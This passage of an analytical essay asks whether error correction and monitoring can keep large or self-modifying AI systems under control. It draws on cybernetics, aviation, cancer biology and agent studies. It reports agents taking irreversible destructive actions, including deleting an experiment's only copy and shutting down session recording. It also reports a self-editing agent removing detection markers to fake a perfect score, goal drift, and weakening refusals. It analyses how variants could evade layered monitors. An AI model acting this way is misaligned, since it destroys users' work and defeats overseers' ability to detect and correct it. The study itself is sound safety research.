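components in total. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and Ellen is right. If m is 0.1, the total is only 1.11 × N. The regress is therefore harmless if monitors are cheaper than the things they monitor.

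If every side effect counts, m is surely above 1. But most physical effects of a circuit, such as the exact pattern in which it warms the air, make no difference to anything the system is meant to protect. Monitoring only the relevant errors can require little overhead. In computer memory, for example, a standard code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. It can correct any single flipped bit and detect any two, including flips in the check bits, without tracking the cosmic ray or voltage change that caused them.

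Checking a result can also take far less work than producing it. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test the answer using a random list of numbers and about three million multiplications. A wrong answer passes one test at most half the time, so it passes 20 tests less than once in a million. All 20 tests together take about 6 per cent as many multiplications as the original calculation.

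Work by AI agents rarely has such an exact test. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs, and the best located it in 27 per cent of software runs and 32 per cent of computer-use runs. They then trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on labelled examples, and it did better than the much larger models. When Scout chose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate rose from 82 to 90 per cent. A small checker can improve a much larger agent, at least where the system can run a task several times and discard the bad attempts.

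Sampling further reduces the amount of inspection needed. If 1 per cent of components share a fault, inspecting 300 at random will turn up at least one faulty component 95 per cent of the time, even if the system has a billion components. The method fails for rare faults. A fault in one component in a million would require a sample of about three million, and sampling could easily miss a fault that is both rare and catastrophic. Sampling also requires an inspector that can recognise the fault, and a checker with the same blind spots as the worker may not.

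Ellen has two further objections that these replies only partly meet. The first is that error correction at one level of a system does little for the next level up. Check bits protect the data in memory, for example, but they don't stop a malicious program that is stored correctly. The second is that it is often unclear what counts as an error in a neural network's behaviour, so nobody can write the equivalent of a check bit. These objections are a good reason to doubt that the coverage achieved in memory chips will carry over to judgement and planning, and the weak results of monitors on agents' runs support that doubt.

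The other objection is that inspection takes time. Ellen argues that a new component's effects may spread too far to correct before the inspection is finished. The system can't pause everything in the meantime because the inspector is one of its parts. But it can keep a new component away from important work until the inspection is over, as software companies do when they release an update to a few machines at a time. Whether that is enough depends on how many new faults a component causes before it is removed, which Ellen does not estimate.

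### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A more general limit comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, set out the law of requisite variety. If two disturbances require different responses and a regulator reacts to both in the same way, it will get at least one of them wrong. To block every disturbance completely, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. The reference page *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula as

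V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the responses, V(E) the variety left in the outcome, and K the variety absorbed by passive buffering, such as the insulation of a house. Variety is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. With 1,024 disturbances (10 bits) and 64 responses (6 bits), at least 4 bits remain, or 16 outcomes. Buffering that absorbs 2 bits lowers this minimum to 4 outcomes.

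In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) combines the law of requisite variety with Conant and Ashby's theorem that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and therefore cannot fully control one. The same reasoning seems to suggest that a superintelligence could not fully regulate the world, because the world has far more possible states than any system inside it.

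But the law applies only to disturbances that affect what the regulator protects and that require different responses. Wind, snow and an open door all cool a house, and a thermostat handles all of them by turning on the heating. According to *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a bacterium copes with a complex environment using two actions, making its random movements more frequent or less frequent. A summary of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* points out that Ashby himself discussed how to regulate systems too large for anyone to know completely. The law therefore doesn't rule out controlling a complicated world, but it does make control harder as the list of things to protect gets longer. Nobody has worked out how much variety protecting human welfare would take.

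Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's observation that a regulator which learns about disturbances only through its own errors can never be perfect. If it kept the error at zero, it would receive no information and could not respond to the next disturbance. Like the calculations for noisy sensors, Ashby's argument shows that some error must remain. It supports Yampolskiy's conclusion that control cannot be complete, but it gives no reason to expect the remaining error to grow.

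### The Boeing door panel and the record of aviation

Correction failed in all three ways with the Boeing 737 MAX 9 door panel in Landry's example. Workers removed the panel without recording it, and no inspector checked it afterwards. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the unbolted panel gradually moved upwards over 154 flights, and nobody noticed before it blew out on 5 January 2024. All 177 people on board survived. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of workers who removed parts. It also criticised the US aviation regulator for not ensuring that Boeing dealt with repeated problems in its parts removal process. As in many of the failed agent runs, signs of the underlying fault were available, but nobody fixed it.

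Like failed runs, accidents are a biased sample, because they include only the cases in which every safeguard failed. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. The risk has fallen sharply even as fleets have grown and aircraft have become more complicated, whereas it should have risen if faults generally accumulated in aviation. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

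The door panel therefore shows that a fault can get past several layers of checks, which hardly anyone disputes. It is poor evidence that such faults accumulate until an organisation loses control. The history of aviation safety offers a better argument for Landry's side. Investigators learned from thousands of accidents, each of which left the rest of the industry intact, and airlines could apply each lesson to many similar aircraft. An AI system could not improve in this way if its parts were all different, or if it could not recover from its first serious failure.

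Even in aviation, fixes sometimes come too late. After a 737 MAX 8 crashed in October 2018, the US regulator warned pilots about the hazard and Boeing began work on new software. A second aircraft crashed in March 2019, before the software was ready. Boeing eventually corrected the design, after the two accidents had killed 346 people.

### Damage that repair cannot undo

An irreversible loss has a growth factor of exactly 1, since nothing shrinks it afterwards. Such losses accumulate even when the stock of faults is steady:

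irreversible losses per day = faults present × chance per fault per day

With 2,000 faults present, each with a one in ten million chance a day of causing an irreversible loss, the system would suffer such a loss about once every 14 years. Halving the repair time would halve the number of faults present and double the average time between losses. Repair can't bring the rate to zero, because every fault exists for some time before it is removed. If even one loss would be intolerable, the system has to guard against it before acting, for instance by checking the action or keeping a spare copy of whatever it might destroy.

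Agents already take irreversible actions. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, none of which the task required. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97 per cent of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The test scored the run as a success. A search for suspicious commands missed 77 per cent of the unsafe actions. *From Trace to Fix* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which an operation appears to succeed but destroys something, and the loss becomes apparent only later. It adds that checks and repairs draw on the same limited budget, so an agent may run out before confirming that a repair worked.

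A saved copy of an agent's state can restore only what it contains. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes internal state, which a system can rebuild, from effects on the outside world, which it can only compensate for. A shop can refund a mistaken charge, for example, but the customer will still remember it. Restoring an agent can also add to the damage, because an agent that doesn't remember making a payment may make it again. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

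Hardly any action in the 95 failed runs reached a shared or outside system, so the runs tested none of this. Their records cannot be used to judge how well a system compensates for external damage.

Irreversible losses compound when they destroy the means of correction. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, the agent shut down the program that was recording its session, and the test again scored the task as solved. If a system loses monitors or backups faster than it replaces them, its coverage falls, so faults last longer and more of them can do further damage.

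## Errors that change the system itself

An error that alters the goals or checks a system uses to define errors can do more harm than the loss of a monitor or backup. The system may then preserve the error as though it were correct, whereas a system that loses a monitor or backup otherwise still works as designed and may detect the loss.

### How many changes a system can survive

A self-modifying system rewrites its own code, retrains its own models or builds its own replacements. Such a change is fatal if it breaks the system's ability to correct itself and nothing outside can restore that ability. Suppose the system makes a million changes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being fatal. The chance of at least one fatal mistake is

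1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Suppose the first change carries a 1 per cent risk, and each later change carries half the risk of the one before. The risks add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … per cent, which stays below 2 per cent however many changes the system makes.

| Risk of each change | After 1,000 changes | After a million | After a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one in a million | 0.1% | 63% | practically 100% |
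| 1%, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … of that | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| 1%, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … of that | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The long-run result depends on whether the risks of all future changes add up to a finite total. In the middle row, the risk falls with every change, but too slowly for the total to be finite, so a fatal mistake is still certain eventually.

Halving the risk with each change is very demanding, because by the twenty-first change the chance of a fatal mistake must be about one in a hundred million, which ordinary testing could not confirm. Yampolskiy has compared promising that every new version will be as safe as the last to promising perpetual motion. The comparison fits the first row of the table, but a system can also make fewer changes or keep a way to undo them. If a preserved older version could undo 99 per cent of otherwise fatal changes, the risk over a million changes would fall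 from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent.

### Drift in today's agents

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents keep the goals they start with. They gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text, much like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

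*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which mostly resisted the pressure. But many drifted when they continued work from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The drift in both studies existed only in the text the agent was reading, so a fresh start with the original instructions would have removed it.

Agents that learn from their own work can carry changes in their behaviour into later tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve by storing memories, writing tools or retraining themselves. One coding agent refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests at first but only 54.4 per cent after it had built up a memory of past work, even though nobody had attacked it or changed the underlying model.

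The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the new versions on programming tasks and stores them in an archive. Its score on a standard set of software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked it to stop falsely claiming to have run tools. They detected these claims using special markers in its logs. One version removed the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

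This is a small example of an error that disables its own detector. It could happen without any intent to deceive, because the search favoured any change that raised the score. The researchers found the change because they had kept a record of every version, and the agent did not control that record. None of these studies followed a system through thousands of rounds of self-modification, so they don't show whether the drift they found would level off.

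### Keeping the original

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by AI could avoid drift for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but does not claim that this is likely. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The argument also depends on developers first finding a way to give AI systems the intended goals, which the writers suspect is possible with enough time and effort.

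The first step is to store the goals without loss. Suppose each bit of a file has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. After a million years, over 40 per cent of the bits in a single copy would be wrong. If the institution instead kept five copies and restored each bit to the majority value every year, a file of a billion bits would have only about a 1 per cent chance of containing any error over the same period. The copies must fail independently, so the institution would keep them in places where no local disaster could destroy them together.

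A perfectly stored goal can still lose its influence on behaviour. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that an AI has to keep learning, and that its values may not be separate from the rest of its thinking. People seem to store their values in habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which experience can change. If AI systems are similar, learning could shift their values too.

Forethought suggests several remedies. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for its judgement. It could also brief several copies differently, in case one explanation of the situation biases the answer. AI systems doing routine work could frequently return to a well-tested state. Less experienced systems could supervise those that need long experience. The supervisors might not understand every action, but they could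 block catastrophic ones. A majority vote would remove random differences.

These remedies work against different kinds of drift. Suppose each task shifts an agent's values by 1 unit in a random direction and by 0.1 units in a direction shared by all agents.

| Method | Typical random drift after a million tasks | Shared drift |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Averaging 100 agents | 100 | 100,000 |
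| Resetting every 100 tasks | at most 10 | at most 10 |

Averaging does not reduce the shared drift, which eventually becomes much larger than the random part. Resetting limits both, but the agent also loses whatever it learned since the last reset. If it keeps notes to avoid this, the notes can carry the drift past the reset, as the coding agent's memory did.

A cautious institution could also keep its AI systems away from situations that might change their values. Forethought notes that, in the extreme, the institution could halt progress in philosophy, or technological progress altogether. The document concludes that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate almost any internal source of drift it wanted to. This conclusion is a judgement rather than a calculation, and eliminating drift could require large sacrifices. A preserved original would also keep any mistake its makers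 had built into it.

### What error-correcting codes protect

Shulman made a related argument in a 2012 blog post about self-replicating space probes. He imagined probes that spread as fast as possible until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then began to produce welfare. The instruction to produce welfare might add only a billionth to a probe's storage. He also argued that redundant copies and error-correcting codes would make mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

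Remmelt Ellen objected that this cannot work for an AGI, which constantly learns new ways of turning inputs into outputs. A code can detect a changed bit, but not a bad lesson that was stored correctly. Shulman replied that Ellen had overstated the codes' role. He said they keep the same programs available for eons, so that those programs can evaluate later changes. He agreed that the codes do not cover everything a system might learn, but said learned changes could preserve a system's properties, good or terrible, for other reasons.

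Ellen saw a contradiction between a probe flexible enough to learn and one that checks new code against original copies. The two goals would conflict if checking meant comparing the code line by line, because every improvement would count as an error. But an old program can evaluate a new one without resembling it. For example, a simple test of whether a list is in alphabetical order will work on any future sorting program, even one that shares no code with today's. Ellen's objection is stronger where no simple test exists. An original AI from centuries earlier might not understand a new technology well enough to judge whether it would harm people.

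In the same exchange, Landry argued more generally that any alignment method has to detect and correct departures from a goal, so it is a form of error correction and has the same limits. It is reasonable to describe alignment this way, but feedback loops are error correction too, and many of them keep errors bounded indefinitely.

Landry also doubted that one small instruction could redirect a vast collection of machines after eons of expansion. He compared it to one person trying to command 100,000 others who are all shouting at one another in an auditorium. This comparison assumes that the machines already have strong competing aims. The theory of substrate needs convergence has to establish that they would acquire such aims.

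Ellen's remaining objection is that if one group launches probes that mutate more freely, and these multiply faster, they could outnumber the faithful ones. How soon depends on how much faithfulness slows growth. If the mutating probes grow 0.1 per cent faster each year, they will outnumber the others a thousand to one after about 7,000 years. If the difference is only a billionth, it will take about 7 billion years. Shulman's estimate of storage supports the smaller difference, but Ellen expects the main disadvantage to be lost flexibility, which neither of them quantifies. Forethought avoids the problem by assuming that the institution has no serious rivals and can stop anyone from creating one.

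### Selection among subsystems

Competition could also arise inside a single AI. According to Petillo's summary of substrate needs convergence, the unforeseeable side effects of an ASI's actions will include some new subsystems that act in more growth-oriented ways than it intended (premise 3). The summary's next premises are that selection favours these subsystems over ones directed towards the AI's original goals (premise 4), that no possible control could prevent them from replacing the others (premise 5), and that they therefore gradually do so (premise 6).

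A subsystem can grow without having growth as a goal. In a factory network, for example, one scheduling program might have a small fault that makes it reserve 5 per cent more computers than it needs. Its jobs would then finish slightly sooner. If other sites copy their settings from whichever scheduler has the shortest delays, the fault will spread. The network would devote more and more of its resources to schedulers that waste them, even though every program was following its instructions.

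*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* lists several sources of such variation. Cosmic rays can flip bits, systems can learn new code from their inputs, machines can assemble hardware differently, and existing parts can connect in new ways. Some variants may help the larger system survive. Petillo compares variants to toxoplasma, a parasite that spreads by changing its host's behaviour. A variant that made the AI more robust while shifting its values would be especially likely to spread.

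Premise 3 is plausible for a system with enough variation. Premise 4 needs more conditions than Petillo gives it. Selection can change a population only if its members make copies that inherit their differences, and those differences affect how many further copies are made. Who decides what to copy also matters. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, discuss a distinction between "breeder" settings, in which people control reproduction, and open "ecosystem" settings. They argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when an AI deployment's capacity to evolve calls for special controls.

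An ASI could select among versions of its own subsystems, as a breeder selects among animals. If the factory network approved a scheduler only after checking how many computers it used, it would be less likely to approve the faulty version. But the ASI would still be selecting on what it measures, so it would favor a version that hid its use of computers.

The distinction comes from Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who warn about AI that evolves without control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that this would be a serious threat but thought they had exaggerated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Unlike premise 5, this argument for acting early doesn't imply that control must fail.

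Selection can also weaken the people or systems that do the correcting. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people can restrict the copying of AI systems that don't comply with their wishes, but only if they have abilities that don't depend on AI. If AI failures become rare, keeping those abilities becomes a net disadvantage, so selection favours people who rely on AI, and the capacity to penalise it declines. Even if people could classify every AI system perfectly, compliant systems would outgrow self-directed ones only while human independence stayed above a threshold. Control can last in the model if AI generations are frequent enough to sustain that independence. These results come from a model, and nobody has yet measured where real societies stand relative to the threshold.

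One commenter on Petillo's post cited falling birth rates as evidence that intelligent beings can defy selection. The decline shows that people's goals can override reproductive success for a few generations, but not that they would do so in the long run, since any heritable inclination to have more children would still spread.

### Growth against removal

The dispute over premise 5 can be reduced to a small calculation. Suppose 10 growth-oriented variants arise each day, existing ones multiply by 5 per cent a day, and monitors remove a fixed share of them. The next day's number is

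next number = (1 + growth rate − removal rate) × present number + 10

With removal at 20 per cent a day, the factor in brackets is 0.85, and the number settles at 10 ÷ 0.15, or about 67, where removals balance growth and new arrivals. With removal at 4 per cent, the factor is 1.01, and the number grows without limit.

| Share removed per day | Variants after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
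| 20% | 67 | 67 |
| 10% | 200 | 200 |
| 6% | 970 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 3,650 | 7,300 |
| 4% | 37,000 | 1.4 million |

If ten times as many new variants arose, every number in the table would be ten times larger, but the same rows would level off. Defenders of premise 5 therefore have to show that at least some variants will always grow faster than any system could remove them. Showing that variants keep arising, or that selection never stops, is not enough.

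The average removal rate can hide such variants. If one new variant in 10,000 is hard to recognise, the first will appear after about 1,000 days on average. If monitors remove only 2 per cent of its copies a day and it survives its first few days, it can have around 48,000 copies after a year, which may make it much easier to notice. If the monitors then learned to remove 20 per cent a day, it would be gone in a little over two months. Containment would fail if the variant disabled the monitors first, or if a year of its activity did irreversible harm.

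In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a critic proposed 100 layers of defence. If evolution got past one layer, the other 99 would detect the failure and replace that layer. Evolution would have to get past all 100 at once, which is not how it usually works. This is a strong reply if each layer can stop a variant by itself, because getting past a single layer then gives the variant no advantage.

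A layered defence is weaker if the layers divide the work between them. Suppose five layers each remove 4 per cent of the variants a day, for a total of 20 per cent. A variant that evades one layer still dies out, but its descendants last longer and so have more time to acquire a second evasion. Added up over all its copies, a variant that evades no layers survives for about 7 days, compared with 9 days if it evades one layer, 14 if it evades two and 33 if it evades three. A variant that evades four layers increases in number. Selection can therefore overcome such a defence one layer at a time, so the layers should overlap completely and should not share a weakness.

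Critics in the same discussion suggested that the ASI could also reduce the amount of control it needs if it stopped modifying itself, merged its subsystems, or stopped becoming more intelligent. It could also leave some of its maintenance to people. *Substrate Needs Convergence* would then not apply, because it covers only fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems.

Petillo answered that someone else would then build an AI without these restrictions, making the safe one irrelevant. He may be right, but this is a different argument from premise 5. A controllable system might lose to a less careful competitor, but that would not make control impossible. An AI powerful enough to prevent rivals would not face that problem, although Petillo thinks it would have to give up some of its integrity to gain that power.

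Another critic suggested that an aligned ASI would shut itself down if it found the theory convincing. Petillo thought this could work in a laboratory but might come too late once the AI had spread across the world. An incomplete shutdown would select for uncontrollable parts, because it would remove the parts that were easiest to stop and leave the ones that resisted.

### Whether anyone has proved premise 5

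The main argument for premise 5 is that a more intelligent system has more components, and their possible interactions multiply faster than any control system can track. But the calculations on coupled components showed that these added interactions need not make errors grow if the design limits what each part passes on.

Petillo calls the claim that complexity outpaces control a central part of the theory. He also says the claim rests on control theory that is "beyond the scope of what I understand or can write about".

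Ellen says that Landry has formalised the reasoning in a precise analytical language but not in mathematics, and that he has never claimed to have a mathematical proof. The two now mostly use the term "formal reasoning".

Ellen and Sandberg have tried to close this gap with a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings together research teams. When they announced it, nobody had stated and proved the claim as a mathematical theorem. They use a toy model based on "hashiness", the degree to which a function mixes up information. A hash function, which programmers use to produce short fingerprints of files, mixes its input so thoroughly that changing one bit changes about half of the output. In the model, simple mathematical functions represent the AI and its control system, and the researchers ask how hard it is to find a rule that keeps the AI's outputs acceptable.

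Suppose an AI can choose among a million actions and one in ten is harmful. If similar actions have similar results, the control system can test a few and avoid the dangerous region. If similar actions have unrelated results, it has to test each action before using it. This takes little work if a simulation can reveal the harm, since the system needs only about 1.1 tests on average to find a safe action. If only one action in a million were safe, it could need up to a million tests. If the system could test actions only by carrying them out, testing would be dangerous even when only one in ten is harmful.

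A theorem about the toy model would therefore not settle how thoroughly a real AI's actions mix their effects, how many of them are harmful or how well it can test them in advance. Sandberg describes the thesis as the claim that no control mechanism can guarantee aligned behaviour, but a system without a guarantee may still have a very low risk of failure. The organisers also left the claim that AI would converge on human extinction for later work. The project does not seem to have published a proof of premise 5 yet.

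*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that no general procedure can decide, certify or enforce the safety of a language model once it is connected to tools and an external memory. A model by itself performs a limited computation for each word it produces, but with these additions it can in principle carry out any computation. The paper also examines what remains possible when the system has finite limits. This impossibility result does not imply that selection will defeat an agent's controls.

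### Copying errors and cancer

Living things have faced both problems, copying errors and selection among their own parts, for billions of years. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a molecule has to copy itself for its message to survive. Let L be the length of the message, u the chance of miscopying each letter, and σ the number of times faster the original multiplies than its mutants. The original persists only if

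σ × (1 − u)^L > 1

This limits its length to roughly ln σ ÷ u. Beyond this limit, called the error threshold, mutants displace the original even though it multiplies faster than they do.

Cells keep their error rate far below the threshold by correcting DNA in stages. In rough textbook figures, the copying enzyme inserts a wrong letter about once in every 100,000 letters. Proofreading removes about 99 per cent of these mistakes, and a separate repair system removes about 99 per cent of the rest. The limits below assume that the original multiplies twice as fast as its mutants.

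| Layers of correction | Errors per letter | Longest message that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Copying enzyme alone | 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 letters |
| With proofreading | 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million letters |
| With proofreading and repair | 1 in a billion | 690 million letters |

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, but changes to most of them make little difference, so those letters do not count towards the limit. A larger system can keep its message if its copying becomes proportionally more accurate. Digital storage can easily meet this condition. Nobody knows the equivalent of u for learned behaviour.

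Eigen's formula also implies that accurate copying can preserve the original only if selection favours it, meaning that σ is greater than 1. If premise 4 is right and growth-oriented variants multiply faster than faithful subsystems, σ is below 1, and even perfect copying will not save the original once such a variant exists. Something has to remove the variants or stop them from multiplying.

The body faces this problem in cancer, which Petillo uses as an analogy. Cells that divide too much have an advantage over their neighbours, even though they may kill the body. The body has several defences against them: cells repair their DNA, damaged cells stop dividing or destroy themselves, most cells can divide only a limited number of times, and the immune system kills some abnormal cells. Cancer often begins with damage to these defences. About half of human tumours have mutations in TP53, a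 gene that stops damaged cells from dividing.

The defences work well but not perfectly. A human body has some 30 trillion cells, and most people live for decades without a dangerous tumour, yet about one person in five develops cancer in their lifetime. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves open whether an ASI's intelligence would make it better at suppressing its variants than the immune system is at suppressing cancer, or whether its scale and complexity would make it worse. Petillo treats the answer as affecting how likely the theory is, not whether it is plausible. But premise 5 is that suppression always fails, so the answer also bears on whether that premise is true.

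Animals of different sizes provide some evidence about scale. An elephant has roughly 200,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives much longer, so if every cell carried the same risk, elephants would get far more cancer. In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that large animals do not seem to get more cancer, an observation now called Peto's paradox. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze et al., 2022) examined records of more than 110,000 zoo mammals from 191 species and found that the risk of dying of cancer was largely independent of body size.

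Two later studies did find more cancer in larger species. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (Compton and colleagues, 2025) used post-mortem records from 292 species and found somewhat more tumours in larger ones. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler and colleagues, 2025) also found that birds and mammals whose ancestors had grown large especially quickly had less cancer than their size would suggest. On current evidence, cancer increases with size, but far less than the number of cells does.

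Better defences probably explain much of the difference. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, while people have one copy from each parent. Bowhead whales, which can live for more than 200 years, repair broken DNA unusually well. One extra barrier could in principle make up for a large increase in size, because the number of cells that can go wrong grows in proportion to size, while each independent barrier multiplies the protection. A barrier that stopped all but one in 200,000 potential cancer cells would cancel the difference in cell numbers between a mouse and an elephant.

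This suggests that control doesn't have to fall behind as a system grows. But the barriers to cancer evolved over millions of years, as many animals died of it and others survived to reproduce. A single worldwide AI would have no such history, so it would have to design its barriers in advance or test them on smaller systems.

Bodies also have a form of reset, because each new animal grows from a single fertilised cell and its parents' tumours normally die with them. A few cancers have escaped this limit. The cells of one dog tumour pass between animals during mating and have outlived the dog in which they arose by several thousand years.

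## Whether more capable systems control their errors better

Large animals have more cells that could become cancerous than small animals do, but they also have better defences against cancer. Greater capability may similarly give an AI system both more errors to control and better means of controlling them. Petillo stressed the additional errors, while the commenter who replied stressed the better means of control.

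### Fewer errors per action, more actions

The optimistic argument is clearest when the job stays the same. A more capable system predicts the results of its actions further ahead, notices more of its mistakes and needs a smaller share of its capacity for the job. If a job that took all of one system's computing power takes a tenth of its successor's, the successor can use the rest for checks, backups and repairs.

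According to the pessimistic argument, a system's job changes as the system improves. Its owners give it larger tasks, which use up the spare capacity. It also gains components, changes more of the environment it has to predict and meets more situations that nobody prepared it for. Suppose it errs in 0.1 per cent of familiar situations and 10 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar share of its work rises from 1 to 10 per cent, its overall error rate rises from 0.2 to 1.1 per cent, even though it has become no worse at handling either kind.

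The two arguments are compatible because they concern different parts of the same calculation:

damage per day = actions per day × errors per action × share of errors not corrected in time × damage per uncorrected error

| System | Actions per day | Errors per day | Share not corrected in time | Damage per uncorrected error | Damage per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with errors in 1% of actions | 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 10 |
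| Ten times as reliable | 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Also takes 100 times as many actions | 100,000 | 100 | 100% | 1 | 100 |
| Also has ten times the reach | 100,000 | 100 | 100% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Also corrects 99% of errors in time | 100,000 | 100 | 1% | 10 | 10 |

In the third row, the system is ten times as reliable but takes a hundred times as many actions, so it makes ten times as many errors. In the last row, better correction brings the damage back to its original level.

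A hundred errors a day add up at a steady rate unless they cause further errors. In the earlier example, a fault that lasted two days caused an average of 0.6 new ones. If a more capable system's wider reach triples that to 1.8, the system has to remove faults within about a day to bring the growth factor below 1.

Whether a more capable agent fails less often depends partly on the tasks its owner gives it. METR's time-horizon measurements show that agents can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. But if an agent's time horizon doubles and its owner then gives it tasks twice as long, it will fail about as often as before.

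### Random errors and consistent errors

Capability may also change the kind of errors a system makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average.

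| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 and 13 equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11 and 15 equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The last column is variance divided by total error, which the researchers call error-incoherence. To measure it, they usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025.

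The random share rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, on every kind of task. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into halves with shorter and longer reasoning. The longer half had a clearly higher random share, even though it was about as accurate. Telling models to reason for longer, however, improved their accuracy and slightly lowered the random share for every model except Sonnet 4. Unprompted long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling.

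Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on all groups of questions and improved fastest on the hardest. As model size increased, the random share of their errors fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, though the researchers describe this rise as noisy.

In a separate test, researchers trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank much faster than variance as model size increased. The models seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it steadily over many steps.

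Random error can fall even as its share of total error rises. For example, if a larger model cuts bias² from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the random share rises from 40 to 67 per cent while random error halves. The paper therefore does not support claims that capable systems accumulate either more or fewer errors.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Test questions and one family of models are limited evidence for such a broad prediction. A model may also give scattered answers because it is unsure, which is little evidence of how it would pursue a goal. The researchers acknowledge a further limit, which is that they believe the objectives in their tasks were specified properly. They expect that if developers train a system on the wrong objective, the resulting bias will dominate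 as the other errors shrink. The water system that counted only crops made this kind of error.

A high share of random error mostly makes errors easier to control, because redundancy can remove random errors. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. With bias² at 1 and variance at 2, averaging ten answers would cut the total error from 3 to 1.2. The researchers note that averaging is often impractical in the physical world, where a system can't undo an action and try again. But a system can often repeat its reasoning before it acts, as the agents in the Towers of Hanoi experiment did when they voted on each move.

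### A large job checked from outside

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an example of these errors and corrections in a very large software project. Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Sumner translated it into another language, Rust, using an early version of the model Claude Fable 5. He ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and merged the result after 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

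He wanted to reduce errors. Zig programmers have to write the code that releases memory, and Bun's developers kept finding places where the program released memory twice or not at all. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

Several checks caught errors in the translation.

| Check | What it caught |
|---|---|
| Two reviewing copies of Claude for each piece of work | Plausible code with hidden faults, such as releasing the same memory twice |
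| Rust's compiler | About 16,000 errors |
| Bun's existing tests | Failures in 972 test files at first, in 23 two days later and eventually in none |
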